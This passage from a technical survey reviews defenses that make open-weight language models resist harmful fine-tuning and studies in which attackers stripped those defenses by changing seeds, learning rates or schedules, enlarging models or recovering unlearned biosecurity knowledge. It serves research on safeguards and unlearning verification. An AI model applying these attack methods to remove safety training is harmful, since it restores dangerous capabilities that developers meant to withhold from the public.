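| With worst-case changes | 30% | 41% | 55% |
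| With random changes | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| With averaged weights | 31% | 57% | 60% |

Averaging the weights from different points in training, which simulates no attack, did nearly as well as the worst-case changes against the weakest attack. The worst-case changes were clearly better after three passes, but with 60 examples every version lost most of its protection. Making $\rho$ larger is not an easy fix, because in another test, on Harry Potter books, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score from 35 to 24 on knowledge the model was meant to keep.

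A defender can also train a second network to produce attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes *AntiDote* as alternating between training this network to generate harmful low-rank adapters and training the model to withstand them. The generator replaces the fine-tuning run, so a new attack needs no inner training steps. The simulated attacks are only as strong as the generator, and they cover only the changes that an adapter can make.

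### Reusing the displacement of a longer attack

TAR needs a lot of compute because it runs a new simulated attack for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* proposes PATCHER, which runs one long attack and records the resulting displacement of the weights, $\delta = w_T - w_0$. For the next several outer steps, PATCHER adds $\delta$ to the current weights and trains the model to give safe answers both with and without it. The attack and defense can also run in parallel on different machines, with the defense using a slightly outdated displacement.

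The paper bounds the relative error of PATCHER's gradient. With $T$ real attack steps and $K$ simulated ones, the leading part of the bound is

$$s\left[M_-T + M_+G\,(T-K)\right],$$

where $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvatures of the attacker's and defender's losses, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, and reusing the displacement adds only a smaller term proportional to $s^2$. But the first term remains even when $K = T$. On the parabola with $sh = 0.01$, it is 5 for a 500-step attack, and the guarantee of progress requires a relative error below 1. The theory therefore supports longer simulations only when the attack's total movement is small.

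In the main experiments, on a 1.5-billion-weight model, PATCHER's benefit depended heavily on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the model trained with PATCHER complied with 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, while the model with ordinary safety training complied with 56%. After fine-tuning on another harmful dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) combines a recorded displacement with a short inner run in an image generator. Artists can add invisible changes to a picture before publishing it, and the provider trains the generator to produce a useless pattern when asked to edit such a picture. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the generator to ignore the invisible changes.

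Kang and colleagues simulated this attack with three to five first-order steps. In the long-horizon version, they first shifted the weights by the amount a full epoch (one pass through the data) moves them, then took the steps from there. They remeasured that shift at every epoch of the defense. They scored protection by how much edits of protected and unprotected copies differed. An ordinary generator scores 0.225.

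| Training | Before attack | After 20 attack epochs | Fidelity on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With the recorded displacement | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The attack removed the short simulation's protection within one epoch. Kang and colleagues found that its five steps covered only 4% of the distance that the real attack covered in ten epochs, while the recorded displacement covered 59%. The recorded displacement's direction was only slightly closer to the real attack's, with a cosine similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.17 for the five steps. Distance therefore seems to have mattered more than direction, which is encouraging for methods that never differentiate through the attack.

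Measuring the displacement took 6.5 of the 36 hours of training on one consumer GPU. The benefit varied between runs, and a second run with the same settings scored 0.495 after attack. The attack was also fairly small, covering 1,460 images in total (20 epochs of 73 paintings), while a single epoch of the defender's simulation covered 3,602.

### What the defenders chose to test

| Defense | Simulated attack | Gradient | Largest model | Attack in the main test |
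|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Up to 16 steps | Through the steps | About 4 million weights | Up to 1,000 steps |
| TAR | 64 steps | First-order | 8 billion | 500 steps |
| MUDMAN | One attacker, updated alongside the model | First-order | 1 billion | Fixed relearning run |
| Booster | 1 step of fixed length | First-order | 9 billion | Partly harmful customer data |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | Worst change within a fixed distance | First-order | 7 billion | 20 to 60 examples |
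| PATCHER | Many steps, reused | First-order | 8 billion | Full fine-tuning on harmful data |
| Kang and colleagues | One epoch, then 3 to 5 steps | First-order | Image autoencoder; attacked part has 34 million | 20 epochs of 73 images |

Only the smallest model was trained with a gradient through the attack itself, so the larger experiments provide little evidence on whether exact metagradients would improve tamper resistance. But they show that an outer loop with a crude gradient can change how a model with billions of weights responds to fine-tuning, and that the change can outlast the simulated attack.

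It is harder to judge how far that protection extends, because the defenders also chose the test attacks. TAR's are the most varied, but only two of its 26 biosecurity attacks used hazardous text from a new source. The other 24 used text from sources that also supplied its simulated attacks. None of the 26 had a learning rate above the highest one in training, even though raising the learning rate is the simplest way for an attacker to cancel the benefit of a flat loss.

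Tamirisa and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their method and found some. An attack that mixed harmless and hazardous training in two stages brought an earlier version's biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. Adding a similar attack to training reduced this to 29.7%, so a defender can patch a known weakness. But the earlier version had no general resistance to that kind of attack, and the final version was still less reliable against attacks that used adapters or certain learning rates.

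Averages also understate the risk, since an attacker needs only one method that works. TAR's average of 35.2% could come from 24 attacks that reached 32% and two that recovered the full 70.5%. The order of the data can also affect the results. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that a software bug had made their test attacks reuse data orders from training. After they fixed it, the protection held consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it varied from run to run. In PATCHER's experiments, where another team chose the attacks, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training.

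## Independent stress tests and proved limits of tamper resistance

Several teams have attacked released or rebuilt copies of defenses they did not design. The attacks removed most of the protection, often after changes as small as a new random seed.

### Rerunning the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into random noise. Unlike TAR, it does not simulate attacks, so it is a useful comparison.

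They reran three of TAR's original attacks on the biosecurity model, using the original code and settings and five random seeds for each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack restored accuracy to over 60% with at least one seed, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The original results were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best outcome.

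RepNoise's official code did not shuffle the attacker's data, so repeating an attack gave the same result. At two of the learning rates tested, the most harmful of five runs with shuffling was about as harmful as an undefended model. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the defense, had already reported that it survived three passes through the harmful data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another at the same learning rate.

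Qi and colleagues also found that when TAR resisted an attack, which it did only sometimes, the attacker's gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that the oversized updates broke the model. With a steadier training schedule, the loss didn't jump and fell smoothly to almost zero. So at least part of TAR's resistance came from making the start of fine-tuning unstable.

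The hazardous knowledge also seems to have stayed in the weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on text from the dataset its developers had used to preserve general ability, the model regained most of its accuracy on biosecurity questions. The developers had found some biology text in an earlier version of that dataset, so the fine-tuning text may still have contained some. RepNoise failed a similar test, in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored most of the harmful behavior. MUDMAN's developers suggested that simulated attacks help a defender erase dormant circuits, but TAR's simulated attacks seem to have led to little erasure.

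TAR also did more damage to the model than its developers' tests had shown. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school math problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. The model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. On one test, it complied with 18.8% of harmful requests outside biology, up from 4.3%, perhaps because TAR's training had weakened the model's original refusals.

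### Searching for the strongest attack

An attacker can also search for settings that work. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such a search against 21 open-weight models, including TAR and four other defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used nine kinds of attack and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of attack and model. For each pair, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some of the attacks counted as successful would have left the model too damaged to be of much use.

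They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and TAR lowered this by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since a less capable model gives less useful harmful answers, the 0.12 reduction probably overstates TAR's effect on refusals.

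Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves on three models of about 8 billion weights, using the default settings from the original papers. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Booster made almost no difference on the two models for which they give a comparison.

Some developers had designed their defenses for weaker attackers, so the team also tried an attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful data, then tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it. Tuning lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned versions still had harmfulness scores of 0.82 or more. This fits the idea that a defense works only against attacks similar to the one it was prepared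 for. But the weak attack differed from the strong one in both length and share of harmful data, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues changed only how long the attacker trains. They applied six defenses to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples.

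The six defenses did not include TAR. Only two of them, Booster and CTRAP, simulate a harmful update, and each simulates just one. The study is therefore good evidence about very short simulations and bounded weight changes, but not about defenses trained against attacks of 64 steps or more.

In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. That alone is weak evidence that the defenses failed, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. Stronger evidence is that on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses often did little to delay it.

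The attack sometimes restored capability that the defense had reduced. With Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations, Llama-2's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse when attacked, but on Zephyr-7B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

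VAA was the one clear exception. It trains the model to keep refusing under small changes to its weights, concentrating on the examples where the model does worst. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate, but the protected model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run and note that a longer attack might still succeed. VAA did less well on Qwen3-8B, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 at the highest learning rate.

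Another testing framework, *TamperTest*, also tracks a model's behavior throughout fine-tuning and combines the measurements into a single score. Tracking the whole run shows whether a defense delays an attack, which a single test at the end can't show.

### How much work TAR adds for an attacker

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted how many fine-tuning steps a model needs to reach 60% accuracy on biosecurity questions. They stopped each run after about 510 steps and averaged over three seeds. GradDiff and NPO are ordinary unlearning methods that don't simulate attacks. NPO-SAM is Fan and colleagues' sharpness-aware method.

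| Learning rate | Undefended | GradDiff | NPO | NPO-SAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 223 | 66 | 73 | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 90 | 46 | 46 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 70 | 40 | 43 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 50 | 46 | 63 | 66 |

The undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B, started at 48%, so it also needed some training to reach 60%. At the rates where TAR failed, it still made the attacker do three to seven times as much work, but 66 steps is a very short fine-tuning run.

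TAR looks much stronger at the lowest learning rate, where its accuracy was still only 31% when the test ended, but perhaps only because the test was too short. With an optimizer like Adam, which the attacker used here, the learning rate times the number of steps roughly measures how far the weights can move. For TAR, that product is 0.00063, 0.00061 and 0.00066 in the next three rows of the table, but only 0.00051 after the 510 steps at the lowest rate. An attacker would use a higher rate anyway.

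The comparison between methods raises doubts about whether simulating attacks during training helps. GradDiff added about as many steps as TAR at the three highest rates, although its results varied a lot between seeds. NPO-SAM lasted at most 17 steps longer than plain NPO. The table doesn't show how much general ability was lost with each method, so it isn't enough to determine which defense is better. But it provides little evidence that preparing for an attack produced a different kind of resistance from ordinary unlearning.

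### A proved limit on slowing the attacker down

Rosati and colleagues also asked whether a defender could make fine-tuning so slow that an attacker would give up. Large steps are unstable in steep directions, so a defender who makes some directions extremely steep forces the attacker to take tiny steps, which makes progress in the other directions very slow.

SpecDef is a defense that blocks fine-tuning while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. When the defense was strong enough, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B broke down at every learning rate tested. Unlike TAR, SpecDef needs no simulated attacks, and it had hardly any effect on general ability. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and a knowledgeable attacker can provably undo it.

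The proof concerns the largest factor by which any of the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector. Call it $M$. The first result is that a defender who wants to raise the curvature without limit, while keeping the outputs the same, has to do it through the weight matrices. This assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's other components don't greatly amplify their inputs. The second result is that an attacker can then reduce

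$$M \quad\text{to}\quad M^{1/k}$$

by making the model at most about $k$ times as large, without changing what it computes. If $M$ is a million, tripling the model's size brings it down to 100, and a model six times as large brings it down to 10. The defender is in a losing race, because squaring $M$ only doubles the size that the attacker needs.

In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the defended model about 4 times as large when SpecDef's strength was 100,000, and about 10 times as large when it was 10 million. At the highest strength, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases would deter some attackers. For a frontier model, the extra memory could be a serious obstacle, but a few hundred fine-tuning steps on a model ten times as large would still take a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

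Rosati and colleagues write that the result applies to any method that works by maximizing the time an attacker needs to converge. Their proof is narrower. It covers defenses that slow training by making the weight matrices stretch vectors a lot, and the bilevel defenses fit that description to different degrees:

- TAR may rely partly on steepness, since Qi and colleagues saw exploding gradients at the start of an attack. The theorem would apply to that part of its protection, although a steadier schedule was enough to defeat it without enlarging the model. TAR also changes the model's outputs, which puts it outside the strict definition in the proof.
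- Booster and sharpness-aware unlearning try to make the harmful loss flatter, so they are not in the class that the proof describes. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening is even easier to defeat, because the attacker can take larger steps, as on the parabola.
- CTRAP aims to ruin the model during an attack, and MUDMAN aims to erase the knowledge. Neither depends on slow convergence. If knowledge is truly gone, restoring fast training doesn't bring it back, because the attacker still has to supply the information.

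The theorem therefore rules out one way for a bilevel defense to succeed, but the outer loop might still find another.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The main alternative to simulating attacks is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered text. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove.

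Running the classifier took 0.83% of the compute used to train a model. That share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same amount of text, because the classifier's compute depends on how much text it processes. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests outside biology.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, over ten times as many as the post-training defenses in the same study. One of those defenses trains the model against simulated attacks on its internal activations, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as algorithmically similar to TAR. They didn't test TAR itself because they considered it too compute-intensive and delicate. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid the post-training defenses, but it didn't give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

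Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that it cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and they note that truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

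The measurements by Rosati and colleagues are less favorable to filtering. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the filtered model reached 60% on biosecurity questions after 126 steps, compared with 66 for TAR. At 0.00001, it was still at 48% after 510 steps. The two studies may disagree because they scored the models differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that could be guessed and also tested models without showing them the options. Rosati and colleagues appear to have used the original questions, on which the filtered model scored 41% before the attack, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to guess. Until someone repeats both attacks with the same questions, the 10,000-step figure should not be taken as a general measure of what filtering can withstand.

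A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example from a web search. Adding a post-training defense helped, but no combination of defenses resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents. Filtering also seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior. A developer can't rely on filtering alone to keep a model refusing harmful requests, which is the purpose for which tamper-resistant training is most needed. A developer also can't filter the data of a model that has already been trained.

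Neither approach has been tested at frontier scale. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights and found them about as easy to corrupt as smaller ones, but didn't test defended models of that size. The forum post says its author knows of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes as models grow.

### Three explanations for the failures

Independent tests show that current bilevel defenses are weak, but not why. This matters because a better way of computing the gradient could fix only some of the possible causes.

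The first-order gradients may be so biased that the outer loop makes the wrong changes. If so, an exact gradient through the same 64 steps should give much longer protection. MLAC's exact gradients did give long-lasting protection, but only in its developers' own tests on a tiny model. The NPO-SAM results are evidence against this explanation, because the first-order gradient is nearly correct for that method and its protection still barely outlasted that of ordinary unlearning.

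The simulated attack may also be too short, in which case a longer simulation should help even if the gradient stays biased. The image-generator experiment by Kang and colleagues supports this, since covering more distance helped. The near-constant product of learning rate and steps for TAR also suggests that its protection fails at a certain distance. But a simulation can fall short in other ways. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to which attacks were used in training, and Qi and colleagues broke it by changing the schedule without lengthening the attack.

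Tamper resistance may also have a limit that better gradients cannot remove. Some limit must exist, because an attacker with enough data and compute could teach the model the missing knowledge from scratch. The important question is whether the limit for bilevel defenses is close to that point or only a few hundred training steps into an attack. Rosati and colleagues proved a low limit for defenses based on steepness, but nobody has proved one for other defenses.

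An experiment on a small model could separate these explanations, but none appears to have been published. A team could add a set of invented facts to the pretraining data of a model the size of GPT-2 and train a second model without them. It would then make four defended copies of the first model, one for each combination of gradient type (first-order or exact) and simulated attack length (64 or 500 steps). All four would use the same mix of attacks, number of outer steps and limit on lost general ability. REPLAY could differentiate through 500 steps while storing about 30 optimizer states, or roughly 45 gigabytes. A separate team would then search for the strongest attack on each copy, repeat it with many seeds, and count the steps needed to recover the facts.

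If the exact gradient gave much better protection at 64 steps, biased gradients would be an important cause. If the 500-step defenses lasted longer with either gradient, the horizon would be an important cause. If all four copies failed long before the model that had never seen the facts could learn them, that would be evidence of a deeper limit, at least at that scale. The team would also need to record the size of the exact gradient. If it vanished, the outer loop would have almost no way to influence the result through the released weights. If it exploded, the defense might still be possible, because a smoother training recipe or a method such as evolution strategies could find a useful direction.

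## Evidence on unlearning: what a gradient through training can and cannot verify

A verifier could judge whether a model has unlearned some facts by counting the training steps an attacker needs to recover them, or by checking whether the model matches one trained without those facts. A model can pass either test and fail the other. A model retrained from scratch on the remaining data passes the matching test by definition, but it may learn the missing facts within a few steps if the rest of its training has prepared it well. A model so damaged that it outputs noise and can't be fine-tuned will never regain the facts, but it doesn't resemble any retrained model.

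### Matching a model that never saw the data

Training and unlearning both involve chance, so Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, define the matching claim with probabilities. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ a model retrained without the *forget set*, which is the data to remove. For every set $O$ of possible models, the definition requires

$$\Pr[U \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[R \in O] + \delta,$$

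and the same with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Unlearning is exact if $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other.

Comparing distributions over billions of weights is infeasible, so Georgiev and colleagues compare outputs. They produce many unlearned and many retrained models, then measure how far apart the two groups' outputs are on each forgotten, retained and new example. An older test only checks whether a model's outputs on forgotten examples resemble its outputs on new ones, so a model that answers at random passes.

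For this claim the inner run is the original training, and MAGIC extrapolates linearly from its exact metagradient. Write $f$ for the trained model's score, such as its loss on one question, and $\beta_i$ for the metagradient of $f$ with respect to the weight on example $i$. For a forget set $S$, the predicted score after retraining is

$$f(\text{all data}) - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i.$$

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed and data order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for an adapter on Gemma-2B. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions also had the right absolute size, which a verifier needs to compare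 them with an unlearned model's loss.

Each score takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single forget set, retraining once takes less compute and gives a model that can be used to answer every question. MAGIC saves compute only when there are many forget sets and few questions, because the $\beta_i$ for one question cover every forget set. For example, a verifier with 100 deletion requests and two questions would need 6 to 10 training runs' worth of compute instead of 100. An average over many questions counts as one score, but it can hide errors that cancel. The method in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the number of passes when the questions have enough in common.

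Developers can also use predicted outputs to make a model unlearn training examples. Ordinary methods raise the loss on those examples, but the developer doesn't know what the loss would be for a model retrained without them, so the methods often stop too early or too late. Georgiev and colleagues predicted the retrained model's outputs with an attribution method that predates MAGIC, then fine-tuned the original model to match them. On two image-classification datasets, this came closer to retraining than other unlearning methods did.

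### How the training recipe affects the prediction

*MathaMAGICal* reports a much less favorable test of MAGIC. Its models had 86 or 152 million weights and learned arithmetic from scratch on a mixture of web text and math problems. In the smaller model, the running gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward through training. At that rate, a gradient starting at 1 would exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 18,000 to 22,000 steps, and the full run had 30,518. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite.

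Limiting the gradient's size during the backward pass made every score finite but not accurate. The scores were useful only over short windows, where training resumed from a saved checkpoint and MAGIC differentiated through just the new steps:

| Model | Steps differentiated | Batch size (512-token blocks) | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 30,518, with limited gradient | 64 | 0.17 and 0.22 |
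| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

In the smaller model's tests, shorter windows were paired with larger batches, so the tests don't show which of the two mattered more. The constant under Adam's square root also had to fall in a narrow range. At zero the scores were not finite, at $10^{-6}$ they were accurate, and at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

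The scores also describe only one training run. Changing the seed, batch size or optimizer produced a ranking of text blocks almost uncorrelated with the original (correlations between −0.01 and 0.09). The formal definition of unlearning compares distributions over runs, so a verifier would have to average predictions from several seeds, each with its own backward pass.

The accuracy of these predictions also depends on the learning rate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tried to predict the effect of removing one example from one update. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation between predictions and actual retraining was 0.28 at a learning rate of 0.000006 and 0.67 at 0.0000005. Treating the optimizer as plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam, roughly halved both correlations. Their method builds on one that approximates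 the Hessian, so these figures don't carry over to MAGIC. But the team also found that the error of a linear prediction grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

### Influence functions that answer another question

Approximate influence functions need only the final weights, so they avoid the long backward pass. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence-function predictions with the effect of deleting single examples and retraining from scratch. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

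Most of the mismatch came from three differences between the formula and actual retraining. The formula describes a small move from the trained weights, not a fresh start, it penalizes large moves, and it assumes training has converged. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, the *proximal Bregman response function*. To compute it, they start from the trained model and raise the loss on the deleted example, while penalizing changes to the model's other predictions and to its weights. Influence function estimates correlated with this target at 0.81 to 0.99.

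Influence functions estimate the effect of raising the loss on some data while holding everything else steady. That is good enough for finding mislabeled examples, but not for verifying unlearning, because it is close to what many approximate unlearning methods do. A verifier who used influence functions as the reference would be comparing one approximately unlearned model with another. Work on large models has the same limitation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this newer target for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

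### Why large forget sets are harder

MAGIC's accuracy falls as the share of removed data rises from 1% to 20%, even though its gradient is exact. A model that learns the average of its training data shows why. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the examples have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, so the trained weight is $p$. If the examples with value 1 count with weight $v$, the trained weight becomes

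$$\frac{pv}{pv + 1 - p}.$$

Its slope at $v = 1$ is $p(1-p)$, so the linear prediction after removing those examples is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, while the true value is zero. The prediction captures 99% of the change when $p$ is 1%, 80% when it is 20%, and half when it is 50%. The slope measures only the effect of removing the first example, which is small while many similar ones remain.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of removed examples, based on the curvature of the outer score. In the averaging model with $p = 0.2$, let the score be the squared error on a forgotten example, $(w-1)^2/2$. Removing the forget set raises the score by 0.18. The linear prediction of this increase is 0.128, and the correction brings it to 0.141. The remaining error arises because the method still predicts the change in the weight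 linearly. The correction improved predictions on six small combinations of model and dataset.

Real forget sets are probably harder than the random subsets that Ilyas and Engstrom removed, because their examples tend to be about the same thing. *MathaMAGICal* reports a relevant test that deleted one type of arithmetic text, an eighth of the data, and trained for eight passes. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The scores of individual worked examples had mostly canceled out, so their sum would have given little warning. Deleting the types with the most extreme scores, helpful or harmful, also hurt performance most, but with only four types the two rankings would agree by chance one time in 24.

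### Relearning tests

To test the second claim, that nobody can cheaply regain the knowledge, a verifier looks for the strongest relearning test:

$$\max_{z}\; A\big(x_T(z)\big) \quad \text{within a fixed budget},$$

where $z$ is the fine-tuning data and settings, and $A$ is accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material.

In a relearning test, the fine-tuning data must not supply the answers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that divides the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. The model unlearns both, the attacker fine-tunes on 80% of the material, and the test measures recovery on the other 20%. If accuracy on that 20% rises, the knowledge was probably still in the weights, although the model may also have learned how to handle the question format. The test does not require training a control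 model from scratch.

On cybersecurity questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6%. A common unlearning method lowered this to 28.7%, and relearning brought it back to 54.6%. The most resistant combination of methods went from 25.9% to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. It targets directions in which the model's internal representations vary little, whereas ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions in which they vary most. Xiao and colleagues derive that an attack of $T$ steps reverses a share of about

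$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

of the change in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, where $c$ is a constant. When the attack has reversed 99% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only 4.5% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. By the same formula, an attack a hundred times as long would reverse 99% there too. Xiao and colleagues argue that the attacker's gradients in those directions average out, which would prevent this, but a test of fixed length can't settle the matter.

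### Tampering tests as lower bounds

Most evaluations try to draw out harmful behavior with prompts. The worst behavior they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, because nobody can try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* compares five kinds of prompt attack with six that change a model's weights or internal activations, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced with eight unlearning methods.

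| Unlearning method | Biosecurity accuracy before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a higher lower bound, even for a model whose weights the developer will never release.

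These attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted all but one of nine fine-tuning attacks, but its models' output was often not fluent. Each result is a lower bound on the accuracy an attack can recover, since a better attack might recover more.

### Optimizing the test itself

A verifier could search for that better attack by using REPLAY to compute a metagradient for the weight on every candidate training example. *MathaMAGICal* used 100-step windows, about as long as a typical relearning test, so the gradients could plausibly be useful over that horizon, though its models were small and still in pretraining. Nobody seems to have published such a search.

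Biased gradients are less of a problem for verifying unlearning than for tamper-resistant training. The gradient only helps choose the test, and the evidence comes from fine-tuning the model. A bad gradient wastes compute, but the verifier can still measure what the resulting attack recovers. Unlike a defender, the verifier can choose a smooth fine-tuning recipe, because any recipe that brings the knowledge back is evidence against unlearning.

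But if the search's outer score uses the hidden answers, the search may find training data that teaches them to the model. Thrush and colleagues showed how precisely optimized data can change a model when they used ordinary-looking articles to write a QR code into its weights. A verifier therefore needs a third set of facts that neither the fine-tuning data nor the outer loop has used. Another check would be to run the optimized attack on a model that never learned the facts.

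Recovery on such a set shows that the knowledge was not gone. A failed search is much weaker evidence that it was, because the landscape may be too jagged for the gradient to help, a truncated or first-order gradient may point the wrong way, or the search may have started from a bad point.

Some defenses are designed to stall gradient methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) trains models so that the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights, and proposes this as protection against relearning. With plain gradient descent, the loss falls by about $s\lVert g\rVert^2$ per step, where $s$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient, so with a gradient 100 times smaller, the loss falls 10,000 times more slowly. Adam rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients and would undo much of this slowdown. A relearning test could therefore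 fail with one optimizer and succeed with another on the same weights.

A verifier can make a failed search more informative by testing the search first. For example, it can teach some models invented facts, suppress those facts with a method known to leave them in the weights, and measure how often the search recovers them. If the search nearly always succeeds, its failure on the real model is meaningful evidence that the knowledge there was not merely suppressed, at least not in that way.

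### Removing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Even a proof that the weights contained no information about the forgotten data would not make these searches unnecessary, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They consider the information that the weights carry about the forgotten data, and the information that the model's internal representation carries about the correct answers. They measure both by *mutual information*, which is zero exactly when knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other.

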